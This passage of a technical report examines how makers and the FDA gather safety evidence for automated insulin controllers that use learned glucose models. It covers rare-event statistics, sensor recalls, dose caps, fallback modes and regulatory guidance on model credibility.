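chance of no events = e^(−rate × person-years)

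A trial with no events rules out a given event rate, at 95% confidence, if the chance of seeing no events at that rate is 5% or less. This requires the rate multiplied by the person-years to be at least 3. Ruling out a rate of 0.066 severe lows per person-year would therefore take 3 ÷ 0.066, or about 45 person-years. Each of the 15 participants would have to use the network for three years without a severe low.

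The table applies the same rate to the studies of people with type 1 diabetes.

| Study | People | Time on the system | Person-years | Expected severe lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network controller | 15 | 18 hours | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| AIDANET | 6 | 7 days | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| Digital twins | 72 | 6 months | 36 | 2.4 |
| Control-IQ+ | 179 | 13 weeks | 45 | 3 (observed) |
| CamAPS FX users | 9,869 | 265 days (median) | about 7,000 | about 470 |

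The rate of 6.6 per 100 person-years is uncertain because it is based on only three events, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 19. It comes from people already experienced with Control-IQ and does not apply to hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Ying and colleagues followed the 75 patients in their program group for only about one person-year in total, so the absence of severe lows in that group is also weak evidence.

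Showing that a new controller is no more dangerous than an old one takes far more people than showing that its rate of harm is below a fixed limit. If the new controller doubled episodes of severe low blood sugar from 6.6 to 13.2 per 100 person-years, a randomised trial would need roughly 350 person-years per group, or 700 people per group for six months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The closed-loop ventilation trial could compare deaths among 1,201 patients because more than a third of them died.

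Researchers therefore use time below 70 or 54 mg/dL as a stand-in, since every participant contributes thousands of glucose readings. This works well when a controller causes slightly too many mild lows, but it can miss a single large wrong dose in an unusual situation, such as when a sensor reads far too high, because one such dose may not change the average. A learned model's errors at the edge of its training distribution are likely to be of this kind.

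### Control-IQ+ and a registry as the control group

Makers of commercial controllers have the same difficulty, and two FDA files show how they deal with it. Neither file identifies a learned patient model in the controller. In 2025 Tandem asked for permission to use Control-IQ+ with Lyumjev, a faster insulin. All 179 participants used their usual type of insulin, Humalog, for about 16 days and then Lyumjev for 13 weeks. Tandem had no control group for the main safety outcomes and instead compared its participants with people of the same ages in the T1D Exchange, a US registry of people with type 1 diabetes.

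In the registry, 6.1% of people had a severe low in three months, compared with 1.7% in the study (p = 0.07). The registry counted only lows that caused a seizure or loss of consciousness, whereas the study counted any that required another person's help. By the registry's definition, the study's figure was 0.6%, or one person (p = 0.02). Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid when the body has too little insulin, affected 2.8% of people in the registry and nobody in the study.

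The comparison favours the study for reasons unrelated to the device. The registry figures come from 2016 to 2018, before Control-IQ existed. Tandem enrolled only people who had used Control-IQ for at least three months, and excluded those with more than one severe low or episode of ketoacidosis in the past six months. Participants could continue after the lead-in period only if they had kept the system in closed-loop mode for 85% of it. The registry makes it unlikely that severe lows were unusually common, but it can't show whether the faster insulin raised the risk for these people. The lead-in is too short to show this either, because at the same rate 179 people would have only about half an event in 16 days.

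In children, sensor readings showed that time below 54 mg/dL in the first hour after a meal rose from 0.16% on Humalog to 0.42% on Lyumjev, as might be expected with a faster insulin. The Lyumjev figure is only about 15 seconds of that hour, and time below 54 mg/dL over the whole day hardly changed. The FDA cleared the change on 21 May 2025 (FDA, 2025). The study had no children under six and nobody with type 2 diabetes, so Tandem used published studies to justify extending the result to them.

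### CamAPS FX: ten trials, 9,869 users and a study still to come

CamAPS FX had much more clinical evidence. FDA's decision summary, in Innolitics (2024), lists ten randomised trials in people aged 2 to 80, including pregnant women. All used the algorithm version the company planned to sell or a functionally identical one. In seven trials that compared CamAPS FX with people's usual treatment, time in range was 9 to 24 percentage points higher with the system.

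The rare events are harder to interpret. Across those seven trials, there were 16 severe lows among about 360 people in the closed-loop groups and 11 among about 360 in the control groups. The counts for ketoacidosis were 5 and 1. If the true risks were equal, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 11 more than 40% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 20% of the time. The totals are crude, since the trials lasted from four weeks to two years and one has CamAPS FX glucose results for only 19 of its 65 closed-loop participants, but they are compatible with either no extra risk or a substantial one.

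The company then analysed data from 9,869 people who had used the app for a median of 265 days, mainly to examine settings that the trials had barely tested. One was Boost, a mode in which the controller delivers more insulin, used for 9 to 13 hours at a time. Reports of severe lows did not increase with longer use, but time below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.0% to about 1%. Ease-Off, which reduces insulin, increased time above 180 mg/dL but not reports of ketoacidosis.

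The dataset covers roughly 7,000 person-years, enough to contain hundreds of severe lows, but the analysis could count only those that users reported. People also choose when to press Boost, and will usually press it when their glucose is high. Their low rate of hypoglycaemia may therefore partly reflect that high starting point, another case of confounding by indication. Someone who pressed it at a normal glucose level might fare worse.

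FDA noted in its summary that the trials included mostly well-educated white participants and few people new to pumps, and were too small to compare rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis. It also mentioned remaining doubts about Boost, Ease-Off and some of the personal glucose targets. The rules for this type of controller let FDA require data collection after a device goes on sale to look for rare harms. FDA (2024) cleared CamAPS FX on 23 May 2024 and stated in the decision summary that it will order a surveillance study to confirm the device's safety.

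## Sensor faults, fallback modes and dose limits

A controller relies on its glucose sensor's readings to set insulin doses. In November 2025 the sensor maker Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors read too low, and New Zealand's health service later warned that this could make the CamAPS FX controller cut a wearer's insulin. No trial of the controller could have revealed the problem, because the fault arose in a sensor factory. Makers guard against such faults by checking inputs, limiting doses and providing simpler fallback modes, but these defences can also fail.

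### Three million sensors from one production line

Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the US, and Abbott estimated that about half had expired or been used. Worldwide, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially linked to the fault; 57 of the events and none of the deaths were in the US. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. In February 2026, the FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

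Abbott said in its US announcement that internal testing had found the fault, but told customers in its *Urgent Medical Device Correction* that it had learned of the fault from users who reported false lows. Those reports may have prompted the testing.

The 57 US reports amount to about one for every 26,000 sensors used or expired, though many events probably went unreported. The 13-week study of Control-IQ+ with 179 people would have needed about 1,100 sensors if each lasted 15 days, the wear time MedTech Dive gives for the Libre 3 Plus. Even if every sensor had come from the faulty line, the study would probably have had no severe event.

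Abbott and the FDA attribute the harm to people's own wrong decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, but people also used these sensors with automated pumps. Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* for New Zealand tells CamAPS FX users where to find the sensor's serial number. *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice from the New Zealand primary-care network Pinnacle Health, warns that falsely low readings can reduce insulin delivery on Ypso pumps controlled by CamAPS. It also describes a national response to reports of severe harm, including intensive-care admissions with ketoacidosis. None of these notices states how many of the injured people used an automated pump.

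The warnings did not reach everyone. In *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025), Medsafe told New Zealand clinicians they did not need to contact patients, who would have received a message in an app. The health service later had staff contact about 1,800 users because some had apparently not received or understood the earlier notices. People who read their sensor through a pump's app may never have seen Abbott's message.

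### A correct patient model with a wrong reading

Suppose a person needs one unit of insulin an hour to keep glucose steady, and one extra unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The controller aims for 110 mg/dL, and its patient model has both figures exactly right. The person's glucose is 110, but the sensor shows 50, so the controller stops the insulin, as it should for a real low. Glucose then rises until the sensor shows 110.

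| Sensor fault | True glucose when the sensor shows 110 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Reads 60 mg/dL too low | 170 mg/dL |
| Shows about 45% of the true value | About 240 mg/dL |
| Stays at 50 whatever happens | The sensor never shows 110, so insulin never restarts |

Each hour without insulin eventually leaves glucose about 50 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise be, so six hours add about 300 mg/dL. The wearer may also eat sugar to treat the apparent low. Without insulin the body burns fat and produces ketones, the acids behind ketoacidosis. A person on an ordinary pump who saw the same false reading might skip a dose, but the pump would keep delivering background insulin. T1D Exchange's *Ketone Management with AID* (2025) lists prolonged automated suspension of insulin as a ketone risk unique to automated systems.

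Feedback can correct errors in a patient model because the sensor shows their effect on glucose, but it can't correct an error in the sensor itself. Validating the patient model doesn't help either, since even an accurate model can make wrong predictions from a faulty reading. An adaptive controller could also learn the wrong insulin needs from the fault, because readings that stay low without insulin look like those of a person who needs very little of it.

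### Checking each reading

The simplest defence is to reject readings that are missing, out of date, impossibly high or low, or too far from the previous one. US rules for this type of controller, which Innolitics reproduces, require it to keep operating safely when data arrive outside the specified bounds. But a false glucose reading of 65 mg/dL would fall within any sensible bounds, because real people can have that level.

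A consistency check compares the reading with other evidence, such as the prediction of a good patient model. If the model predicts that glucose should have risen by 80 mg/dL after several hours without insulin, but the reading has not moved, the sensor may be faulty, or the person may be exercising or more sensitive to insulin than the model assumes. The controller can't distinguish between these causes, but it can prompt the person to do a finger-prick test.

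A second measurement could also help identify false glucose readings. On 25 August 2026 the FDA authorised the Libre Duo, the first wearable sensor that measures both glucose and ketones (FDA, 2026). High ketones would be a reason to distrust a low glucose reading, although one fault in the device could affect both measurements.

Software that handles missing data can introduce errors. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in one version of the pump software when used with Control-IQ+. If the sensor lost its connection and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software miscalculated the trend and could deliver too much or too little insulin. The record covers 85 Mobi pumps, and Tandem told customers to turn the automation off.

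Engineers can test for such defects by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault and observing the device's response. For this defect, they could remove readings from recorded glucose traces and compare the resulting doses with those for the complete traces. They would need to test gaps of many lengths at every glucose level, because tests below 255 mg/dL would not have revealed it.

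### Detecting data unlike the training data

Each reading can be plausible on its own even when the combination of glucose, insulin and time is not. A detector of unfamiliar data scores how closely the whole combination resembles the training records, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest ones. If the score is poor, the device stops relying on the learned model. Training can also penalize unfamiliar treatments, but the detector works while the device is treating someone.

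The detector's threshold trades missed faults against false alarms. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a detector that flags 1% of normal readings gives about three false alarms a day, and the user may learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

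An average miss rate can also be lower than the miss rate in the most dangerous cases. The glucose alarms that Namazi and Shakeri tested missed a larger share of the lows that began soon after a bolus than of other lows. Those alarms forecast low glucose, but a detector of unfamiliar data could have the same weakness.

A false low glucose reading may look like the training data, which contain many readings near 60 mg/dL with insulin stopped because automated systems stop insulin during real lows. The false low becomes unusual only when it lasts much longer than real ones do. A detector that uses only the last 30 minutes of data would have little evidence to distinguish the two, but one that uses six hours might detect the fault.

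To measure the miss rate, testers could add false lows and highs of different sizes and durations to recorded or simulated data, then report the miss rate for each kind of fault separately at a fixed false-alarm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of one kind would take about 300 independent cases with no misses, so 300 copies of one fault in the same virtual patient would not be enough.

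### Limits on the dose

A fixed cap on insulin does not require a patient model. According to a comparison by the US association of diabetes educators (ADCES, July 2026), Omnipod 5 raises background insulin to at most 400% of its base rate. The twiist system has a maximum set in the user's settings, and the recommended value is five times the highest programmed rate.

A cap on the insulin rate helps most when a sensor reads too high. Abbott also had this fault in a batch of Libre 3 sensors that it recalled in September 2024, with two reported injuries (American College of Physicians, 2024). But a cap only slows the harm. For the person in the example above, 400% is 4 units an hour, three more than needed. One hour at that rate would eventually lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, for example from 200 to 50. The controller therefore also needs a limit on how long it can stay at the cap.

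A dose cap does not protect against a falsely low glucose reading, which can make the pump deliver too little insulin. A minimum dose would help, but it would be dangerous when the patient's glucose really is low.

A more flexible limiter forecasts the result of each dose before allowing it. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) describes one for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A second network, trained on data from the controller's simulated patients, forecasts glucose under several candidate series of doses. The program rejects any series forecast to bring glucose below 54 mg/dL and chooses the highest-scoring series from the rest. If it rejects them all, a separate safety controller chooses the dose.

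Simulated adults spent 72.51% of the time in range, a reported 2.54% increase over the baseline model. Severe highs and lows did not become more frequent, but that is a modest result for a safety device, since the 54 mg/dL rule is meant to make severe lows rarer.

The simulation also favours the limiter. Its test patients use the 2008 UVA/Padova equations, which understate low glucose. The forecasting network learned from patients simulated with the same equations, so it will probably make larger errors in people. The limiter must also do most of the dose restriction, because the controller's own maximum is usually 5 units a minute. Five minutes at that rate would deliver 25 units, more than half of what many adults use in a day.

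The limiter also relies on the sensor. If readings are 30 mg/dL too high, it will accept a dose with a forecast low of 60, and real glucose will fall to about 30. If readings are far too low, it will reject every useful dose and worsen the insulin shortage.

Engineers can test a limiter by replacing the controller with a program that always outputs the maximum dose, and then with one that outputs random doses. They should also make the limiter's forecasts wrong on purpose, for example by halving the assumed insulin effect, and bias the sensor at the same time.

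### Backup controllers and preset rates

A backup controller should be simple enough to test thoroughly and should not depend on the input that has failed. If an input check, a limiter and a backup controller each miss 10% of sensor faults, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of faults get past all three. If all three rely on the same glucose reading, one false reading can cause all three to fail, and the share of faults missed could be close to 10%. Testing each defence separately would not reveal this dependence.

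The simplest backup ignores glucose and delivers insulin at a preset rate, as CamAPS FX does. In automatic mode, the app replaces the pump's programmed background rate and stays in control until the user turns it off. According to FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, these conditions prevent automatic mode from running:

- glucose data are unavailable, including while a new sensor warms up
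- the app has lost contact with the pump
- insulin delivery on the pump is suspended
- the user has exceeded the total daily insulin dose
- Bluetooth is off on the pump or phone
- the pump does not allow an extended bolus

The app keeps trying to restart automatic mode, and after about 30 minutes the pump returns to its programmed rate. It also does so within 30 minutes if the phone loses power or the app has an error it can't recover from. For the person in the example, 30 minutes without insulin is a shortfall of half a unit, which raises glucose by about 25 mg/dL. Thirty minutes at four times the usual rate would deliver 1.5 units too many, which lowers glucose by 75 mg/dL, so a lost connection is more dangerous just after the controller has raised the rate.

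None of the listed conditions covers a reading that arrives on time but is wrong. The closest is suspended delivery, but an app that commands zero insulin because of a falsely low glucose reading is still in control of the pump. CamAPS FX may have checks not described in the summary, but the warning in New Zealand suggests they did not reliably catch this fault.

ADCES's comparison shows that some systems respond to more than lost data.

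| System | Response to missing glucose data | Response to doubtful readings or a long suspension |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Fixed rate chosen by the algorithm, then manual mode unless the user enters a finger-prick result in time | The same, if the software doubts the sensor or delivery stays at its minimum or maximum |
| Omnipod 5 | Fixed rate chosen by the algorithm after 20 minutes | Alarm after a long suspension, then the fixed rate until the user clears the alarm |
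| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed rate after 20 minutes | None listed |
| twiist | Programmed rate within 30 minutes | None listed |
| iLet | Doses based on finger-prick results for up to 72 hours, then no insulin | None listed |

Omnipod 5's alarm is the most direct defence against a false low because it responds to the missing insulin, even if the sensor error goes undetected. But a user who trusts the sensor may clear the alarm and return to full automation.

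A sensor fault can also make the fixed fallback rate wrong. MiniMed and Omnipod 5 calculate this rate from the user's total daily insulin, which MiniMed updates every midnight and Omnipod at each change of pump. If falsely low readings have reduced a person's insulin for two days, the fallback rate may be too low as well. A rate programmed by a clinician avoids this problem but may be out of date.

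A preset rate can also do harm if the connection fails while a controller is withholding insulin for a real low, because the pump will resume delivery while glucose is still low. Engineers should therefore cut the connection during a real low, just after a large dose and while the pump is blocked, and run each test until the connection returns. FDA's rules for these controllers already require test results for events such as blockages during a loss of communication.

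### When a safety check stops the insulin

Pumps also check themselves for blockages in the tubing and stop if they find one. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026 Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's notice. That is more than Abbott had reported for its faulty sensors by January, although the two counts cover different periods and numbers of users. A separate notice, FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, warns that some versions of the Mobi software could report a motor failure that had not happened, and advises users to switch to their backup method of insulin delivery.

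Makers should therefore measure how often a safety check raises a false alarm as carefully as how often it misses a real fault. They should also test what happens when nobody responds. A tester could trigger a false blockage alarm at 2 a.m. and leave it unanswered for six hours. In the example, the patient would miss six units of insulin and their glucose would rise by about 300 mg/dL. The pump could recheck the line after a few minutes instead of waiting for the user, but engineers would have to confirm that a real blockage did not then clear and release the trapped insulin all at once.

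## What the FDA and engineering standards ask for before clearance

The FDA expects makers of closed-loop devices to look for sensor faults, false alarms and failed fallbacks before sale, and it has published guidance on how to do so. Its guidance on showing that a physiological model is credible does not cover models learned from data. A company that wants to set insulin doses from a neural network's forecasts therefore has to piece the requirements together from several documents and ask the agency about the gaps. Most of the guidance is not binding, and makers may take another approach that satisfies the law, but insulin controllers must also meet binding rules called special controls.

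### Hazards, limits and fallback

In its 2023 closed-loop guidance, FDA asks makers to analyse hazards from the patient, the device and the user.

Patient hazards arise when the body responds in a way the designers did not expect. Makers should work out how long a treatment takes to act, how much its effect differs between people and over time, and how other drugs or closed-loop devices affect it. They should also compare what the device measures with what a clinician would consider, because a controller that reacts to one number may replace a decision that used to be based on a full examination.

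Device hazards include noise, delays, lost connections and a pump that delivers a different amount than the controller commanded. FDA warns that a sensor can be accurate enough on its own but not in a closed loop. It asks makers to check recalls and injury reports for any component already on the market, and to have a process for noticing when another company changes a component. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that FDA added calibration drift and sensor failure to its list of sensor risks after comments from GE and Medtronic's respiratory business. This addition would have helped only partly with the faulty Libre 3 sensors, because the fault came from a production line, not the design.

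The main use hazard is that people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Automation can also hide a worsening illness. If a device holds blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, the blood pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving and warn when it nears its limits. If safety depends on the user stepping in, the FDA wants test results showing that users do.

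Under the guidance, makers should also define what information the device must have before automation starts, and limit the dose, its rate of change and the total, including drug that has not yet acted. They should show that the device meets its specifications across its adjustable settings, in normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions. This soon requires too many tests to run on people or animals. A controller with five settings, each with four possible values, has 1,024 combinations, and testing each on 100 virtual adults with ten kinds of fault takes more than a million runs.

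Makers should design fallback modes around how long a person needs to respond. FDA also recommends that, before automation resumes, a device ask the user about any treatment they gave. Suppose a person's pump loses its connection and they inject five units of insulin by hand. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the injection will eventually lower it by 250 mg/dL. A controller with no record of the injection may add more insulin while glucose is still high.

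FDA asks makers of learned controllers to describe the network, the training and the data, and to explain how the data represent the intended patients. It does not intend the guidance to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it refers makers to the Q-Submission process for feedback on their test plan before they apply.

### Patient models as evidence

The FDA accepts that simulation can supplement or replace some animal and clinical studies of a closed-loop device. It recommends assessing every patient model for its context of use, whether engineers used it to design the controller or to test it. Manufacturers should examine the processes the model leaves out, the variation within and between patients, and whether the validation data suit the purpose. If a model matches animal data, for example, the manufacturer still needs to argue that people respond in the same way.

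In an entirely virtual test, the sensor and pump are models too, and their errors combine with the patient model's. If a sensor model is typically off by 10 mg/dL and a patient model by 15, independent errors combine to about 18 mg/dL, the square root of 10² + 15². In a closed loop, the controller reacts to the errors and can shrink or enlarge them, so engineers have to repeat the simulation with many plausible error values. Connecting the real pump to a simulated patient removes the pump model's error, but the test rig can add delays, which the FDA wants makers to measure.

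The FDA will consider several kinds of support for a model, including earlier versions of it, tests of its parts and a good fit to clinical data. A good fit is reasonable support for equations that fix the direction of insulin's effect, but poor support for a learned model, because the networks that Ibrahim and colleagues and Namazi and Shakeri tested could forecast well and still get insulin's effect wrong.

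### Influence and consequence

To assess a model's credibility, FDA relies on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The standard assumes that engineers can validate a model with controlled laboratory experiments, as they can for a model of a metal implant's strength. FDA's guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) extends the standard to models that need other evidence, such as comparison with patients. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained the guidance's nine steps in a webinar of the same title.

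The maker starts with the question of interest, a specific question about the device or patient. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The maker then defines the context of use, which covers what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence the maker will use.

Model risk comes next. It has two parts, which makers place on a grid:

model risk = influence of the model on the decision × consequence of a wrong decision

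Influence is high if the model supplies nearly all the evidence and low if it only adds to trials or laboratory tests. Consequence is the harm to the patient if the answer to the question is wrong, judged by how severe and how likely that harm is, and it does not depend on the model. The multiplication sign is only shorthand, because the standard has no formula that turns the two judgements into a number.

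The maker then plans the evidence. FDA lists eight kinds:

- checks of the computer code
- fits to data during development
- laboratory tests
- comparisons with animals or patients
- comparisons of a virtual population with a real one
- known behaviour that the model reproduces although nobody built it in
- arguments that the equations and assumptions are plausible
- estimates of numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use

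For each kind of evidence, the maker defines levels of rigour and picks one to suit the risk. A laboratory test, for example, might use one sample, several, or enough for statistical analysis. Before collecting the evidence, the maker explains why the plan should be sufficient and can ask the FDA for its opinion. Afterwards, the maker judges whether the evidence is sufficient and writes a report.

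FDA staff acknowledged in the webinar's question session (2024) that this final judgement is sometimes subjective. Two companies with the same evidence could reach different conclusions, but stating their reasons in advance makes it harder for them to lower the standard after a poor result.

The framework covers models built from physical or physiological laws and excludes those that are purely statistical or learned. For models that combine both, Pathmanathan recommended separating the learned part from the equations as far as possible and applying the guidance to the equations. This works when a network only corrects the output of a physiological model, but less well when the network changes the model's parameters from minute to minute, as in *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild*, because every prediction depends on both the network and the equations.

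The steps do not depend on equations. FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug development applies nearly the same sequence to AI models, according to the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, so it is reasonable to try the steps on a learned patient model.

### One glucose network, two jobs

Suppose a company trains a neural network on records from adults with type 1 diabetes who use an existing pump. It first uses the network to simulate patients when testing a new controller, then considers putting the network inside the pump to make the controller's predictions.

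| | Test bench | Predictor in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the controller keep glucose above 54 mg/dL if the sensor drops out for an hour after a meal? | How much insulin should the pump deliver in the next five minutes? |
| Context of use | Simulated adults, alongside hardware tests and a clinical trial | Forecasts of one wearer's glucose under several possible doses |
| Influence | Medium, if the trial will include such dropouts | High, because nobody checks each dose |
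| Consequence | High (severe hypoglycaemia) | High (severe hypoglycaemia) |
| Model risk | Medium to high | High |

The simulation's influence depends on the question. A trial will probably include some lost connections after meals, so the simulation is not the only evidence about them. But no ethics committee would let researchers leave a sensor reading 60 mg/dL too high uncorrected for six hours in people at home. The simulation therefore supplies almost all the evidence about that fault, and its influence is high. A company that called the influence low in this case because it was also running a trial would be counting evidence that the trial cannot provide.

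A network used as a test bench has to represent a population. Its virtual adults should vary as much as real adults do and have as many episodes of low glucose, but they need not match particular people. The company could take a trial in which researchers changed the insulin treatment, simulate both treatments, and compare the average and spread of the simulated responses with the real ones. The trial should include doses as large as the new controller will order, and the network should not have been trained on its data. The company should report results below 70 and 54 mg/dL separately, because the 2008 UVA/Padova simulator matched average glucose but missed half of the low episodes.

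Inside the pump, the network has to be right about the person wearing it. The accuracy it needs follows from the harm to avoid. Suppose the controller chooses one dose to bring glucose to 110 mg/dL, and real glucose must not fall below 70. Each unit really lowers glucose by s, but the network predicts m. The controller orders (start − 110) ÷ m units, and glucose falls by

(start − 110) × s ÷ m

This must be no more than start − 70, so

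m ÷ s ≥ (start − 110) ÷ (start − 70)

| Starting glucose (mg/dL) | Smallest safe value of m ÷ s | Largest safe underestimate of insulin's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 250 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 300 | 0.83 | 17% |

A specification of "within 30%" would be safe for corrections from 180 mg/dL but not from 250. Specifying the average error is not enough either, because errors that average zero across wearers with a standard deviation of 15% would still make the network underestimate insulin by more than 22% in about 7% of wearers. Dose caps and later readings would reduce the danger, while a sensor that reads too high would add to it.

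Old records can't supply this evidence because of confounding. The company could instead run a supervised study in which a computer randomly chooses doses slightly larger or smaller than usual, within safe limits. The company could compare the measured difference in glucose with the network's prediction. Each participant would need several doses of each size, because a person's response varies from day to day. Shadow execution could then show which doses the new controller would order in ordinary life, and supervised trials could test those doses before people used the system at home.

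A network that is good enough to be a pump's predictor may still be a poor test bench. Engineers use a test bench to find out what happens after something has gone wrong, for example when glucose is 45 mg/dL and ten units of insulin have yet to act. A pump can switch to a simple rule in that state and stop delivery, so its predictor may never need to be accurate there.

Overall, though, the pump needs more evidence. FDA staff said in the webinar that when the model is itself the device, its influence is generally much higher and they may expect more credibility. They also said that a company could in theory seek approval for a device in the highest risk class with simulations alone, but that this would be quite challenging in practice.

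### The binding rules for insulin controllers

The special controls for insulin controllers in federal regulation 21 CFR 862.1356, which Innolitics' *CamAPS FX* reproduces, require clinical data. The data must represent the device's performance in its intended users and in clinically relevant situations, and be sufficient for every use the maker claims. If the controller works with several kinds of insulin, the maker needs data for each or a clinical reason for omitting them, which is why Tandem had to justify adding Lyumjev.

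Other requirements cover the system around the controller:

- A study must show that intended users can operate it safely.
- It may take glucose readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
- It must keep a record of commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections.
- The label must rule out use in children except where data show that it is safe for them, and must report the rates of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis in the clinical study.

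These rules do not mention patient models. They apply to the whole controller, whether it contains equations, a neural network or neither, and a maker cannot substitute accurate forecasts for results in people. Requiring those results protects strongly against a network that forecasts well but incorrectly estimates insulin's effect, though not against errors too rare to appear in a trial.

The regulation sets no minimum number of participants and no required time in range. It repeatedly requires what is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so reviewers have considerable discretion. For example, FDA cleared the CamAPS FX app although only two of its ten trials enrolled people in the United States, but it limited the uses the app could claim. The app may be used with NovoLog and Humalog from the age of two and in pregnancy, but with the faster insulins Fiasp and Lyumjev only in adults who are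 not pregnant. It should not be used by hospital inpatients.

Representative data matter more for a learned controller, because a network may get even the direction of insulin's effect wrong in an unfamiliar wearer.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* as a draft in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft refers makers of closed-loop devices to the 2023 guidance, which offers no specific recommendations on machine learning.

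The draft is most detailed on data. FDA recommends that makers:

- test on data from different clinical sites from those that supplied the training data, and keep the test data away from the developers
- consider at least three geographically diverse US sites for clinical validation
- report performance separately for groups such as age, sex and severity of disease
- describe the model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one
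- explain how they generated any synthetic data and why it suits the purpose

Under FDA's advice on synthetic data, patient simulators would be subject to review even when they are not part of the finished device, such as the one that generated the simulated days used to train the University of Virginia's neural-network controller. FDA also suggests that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, which would be difficult for a maker with trials like those of CamAPS FX.

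FDA's draft guidance fits diagnosis better than treatment. It warns that a network may learn misleading clues, such as a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas, and recommends testing against a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. A test on photographs without rulers would reveal that error. An insulin dose has no complete reference standard, because nobody can observe what the same person's glucose would have done at the same moment with a different dose. Testing at separate hospitals does not solve this either, because the same confounding is likely to be present at every site.

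The draft asks makers who rely on performance monitoring to control a risk to describe how they will detect a change in performance, find its cause, correct it and inform users. For a glucose predictor, makers should track forecast error, but also how glucose responds when the dose changes and how often the controller orders doses outside the validated range, because forecast error can stay low as long as doses are small. A change control plan can settle questions about automatic updates in advance.

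The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts therapeutic devices that measure the patient and largely determine the treatment themselves, including closed-loop systems, in the highest risk class. An independent body must assess them before sale, normally with clinical investigations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. The UK's regulations date from 2002 and follow older EU directives, and its regulator, the MHRA, still accepts many devices certified in the EU. Neither the EU nor the UK has an equivalent of the US special controls specific to insulin controllers. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators were still developing frameworks for products that use generative AI in October 2026.

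### A validation statement for each twin

Vallée argues that the evidence for a digital twin should match the claim made for it. If a twin is used to compare doses, its maker should show that the twin's predictions are accurate, that it stays reliable when treatment changes, that its updating is stable, and that acting on its output has acceptable consequences. Vallée compares such a twin to a scientific instrument, which is reliable only within its operating range.

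The validation statement that Vallée recommends would describe that range. The table gives invented entries for the glucose network and the nearest FDA request.

| Item | Example for the glucose network | What FDA already asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with type 1 diabetes, not pregnant, not taking steroids | Intended users in the clinical data and on the label |
| Prediction horizon | Up to two hours | No separate request, but it belongs in the context of use |
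| Supported interventions | Corrections of up to 4 units of one named insulin | Named insulins and delivery limits |
| Uncertainty | Underestimates insulin's effect by more than 20% in at most 1% of wearers | Uncertainty analysis for models used in testing |
| Known failure conditions | Exercise, fever, first day of a new sensor | Description of the device's limits and fallback modes |

FDA already asks for much of this, but mostly about the device. For example, a label may state that a pump can deliver 25 units without disclosing that the company compared the network's predictions with real responses only for doses up to 4 units. The tested limit matters more for a learned model, because a controller that orders 8 units is relying on predictions that nobody has checked. Companies can report this limit only to FDA, so clinicians and researchers may never see it.

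A published statement of a model's limits is useful, but it protects patients only if the software also enforces those limits. Pump software can block orders above 4 units that rely on an untested forecast, and setup can include a question about pregnancy. The software can't easily detect a fever, though, and few wearers will remember a list of exceptions. The statement also leaves out unknown failures, and it can go out of date if the digital twin keeps updating, since a model that passed the tests in January may behave differently in June. These are good reasons to build the limits into the software and repeat the tests.

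Industry is concerned about cost and delay. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that sorts generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, much as V&V 40 uses influence and consequence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach but warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools. The randomised dosing study in the example would take time and money, but an insulin controller must go through a clinical trial anyway, and a company could build part of the dosing comparison into an early supervised stage of that trial.

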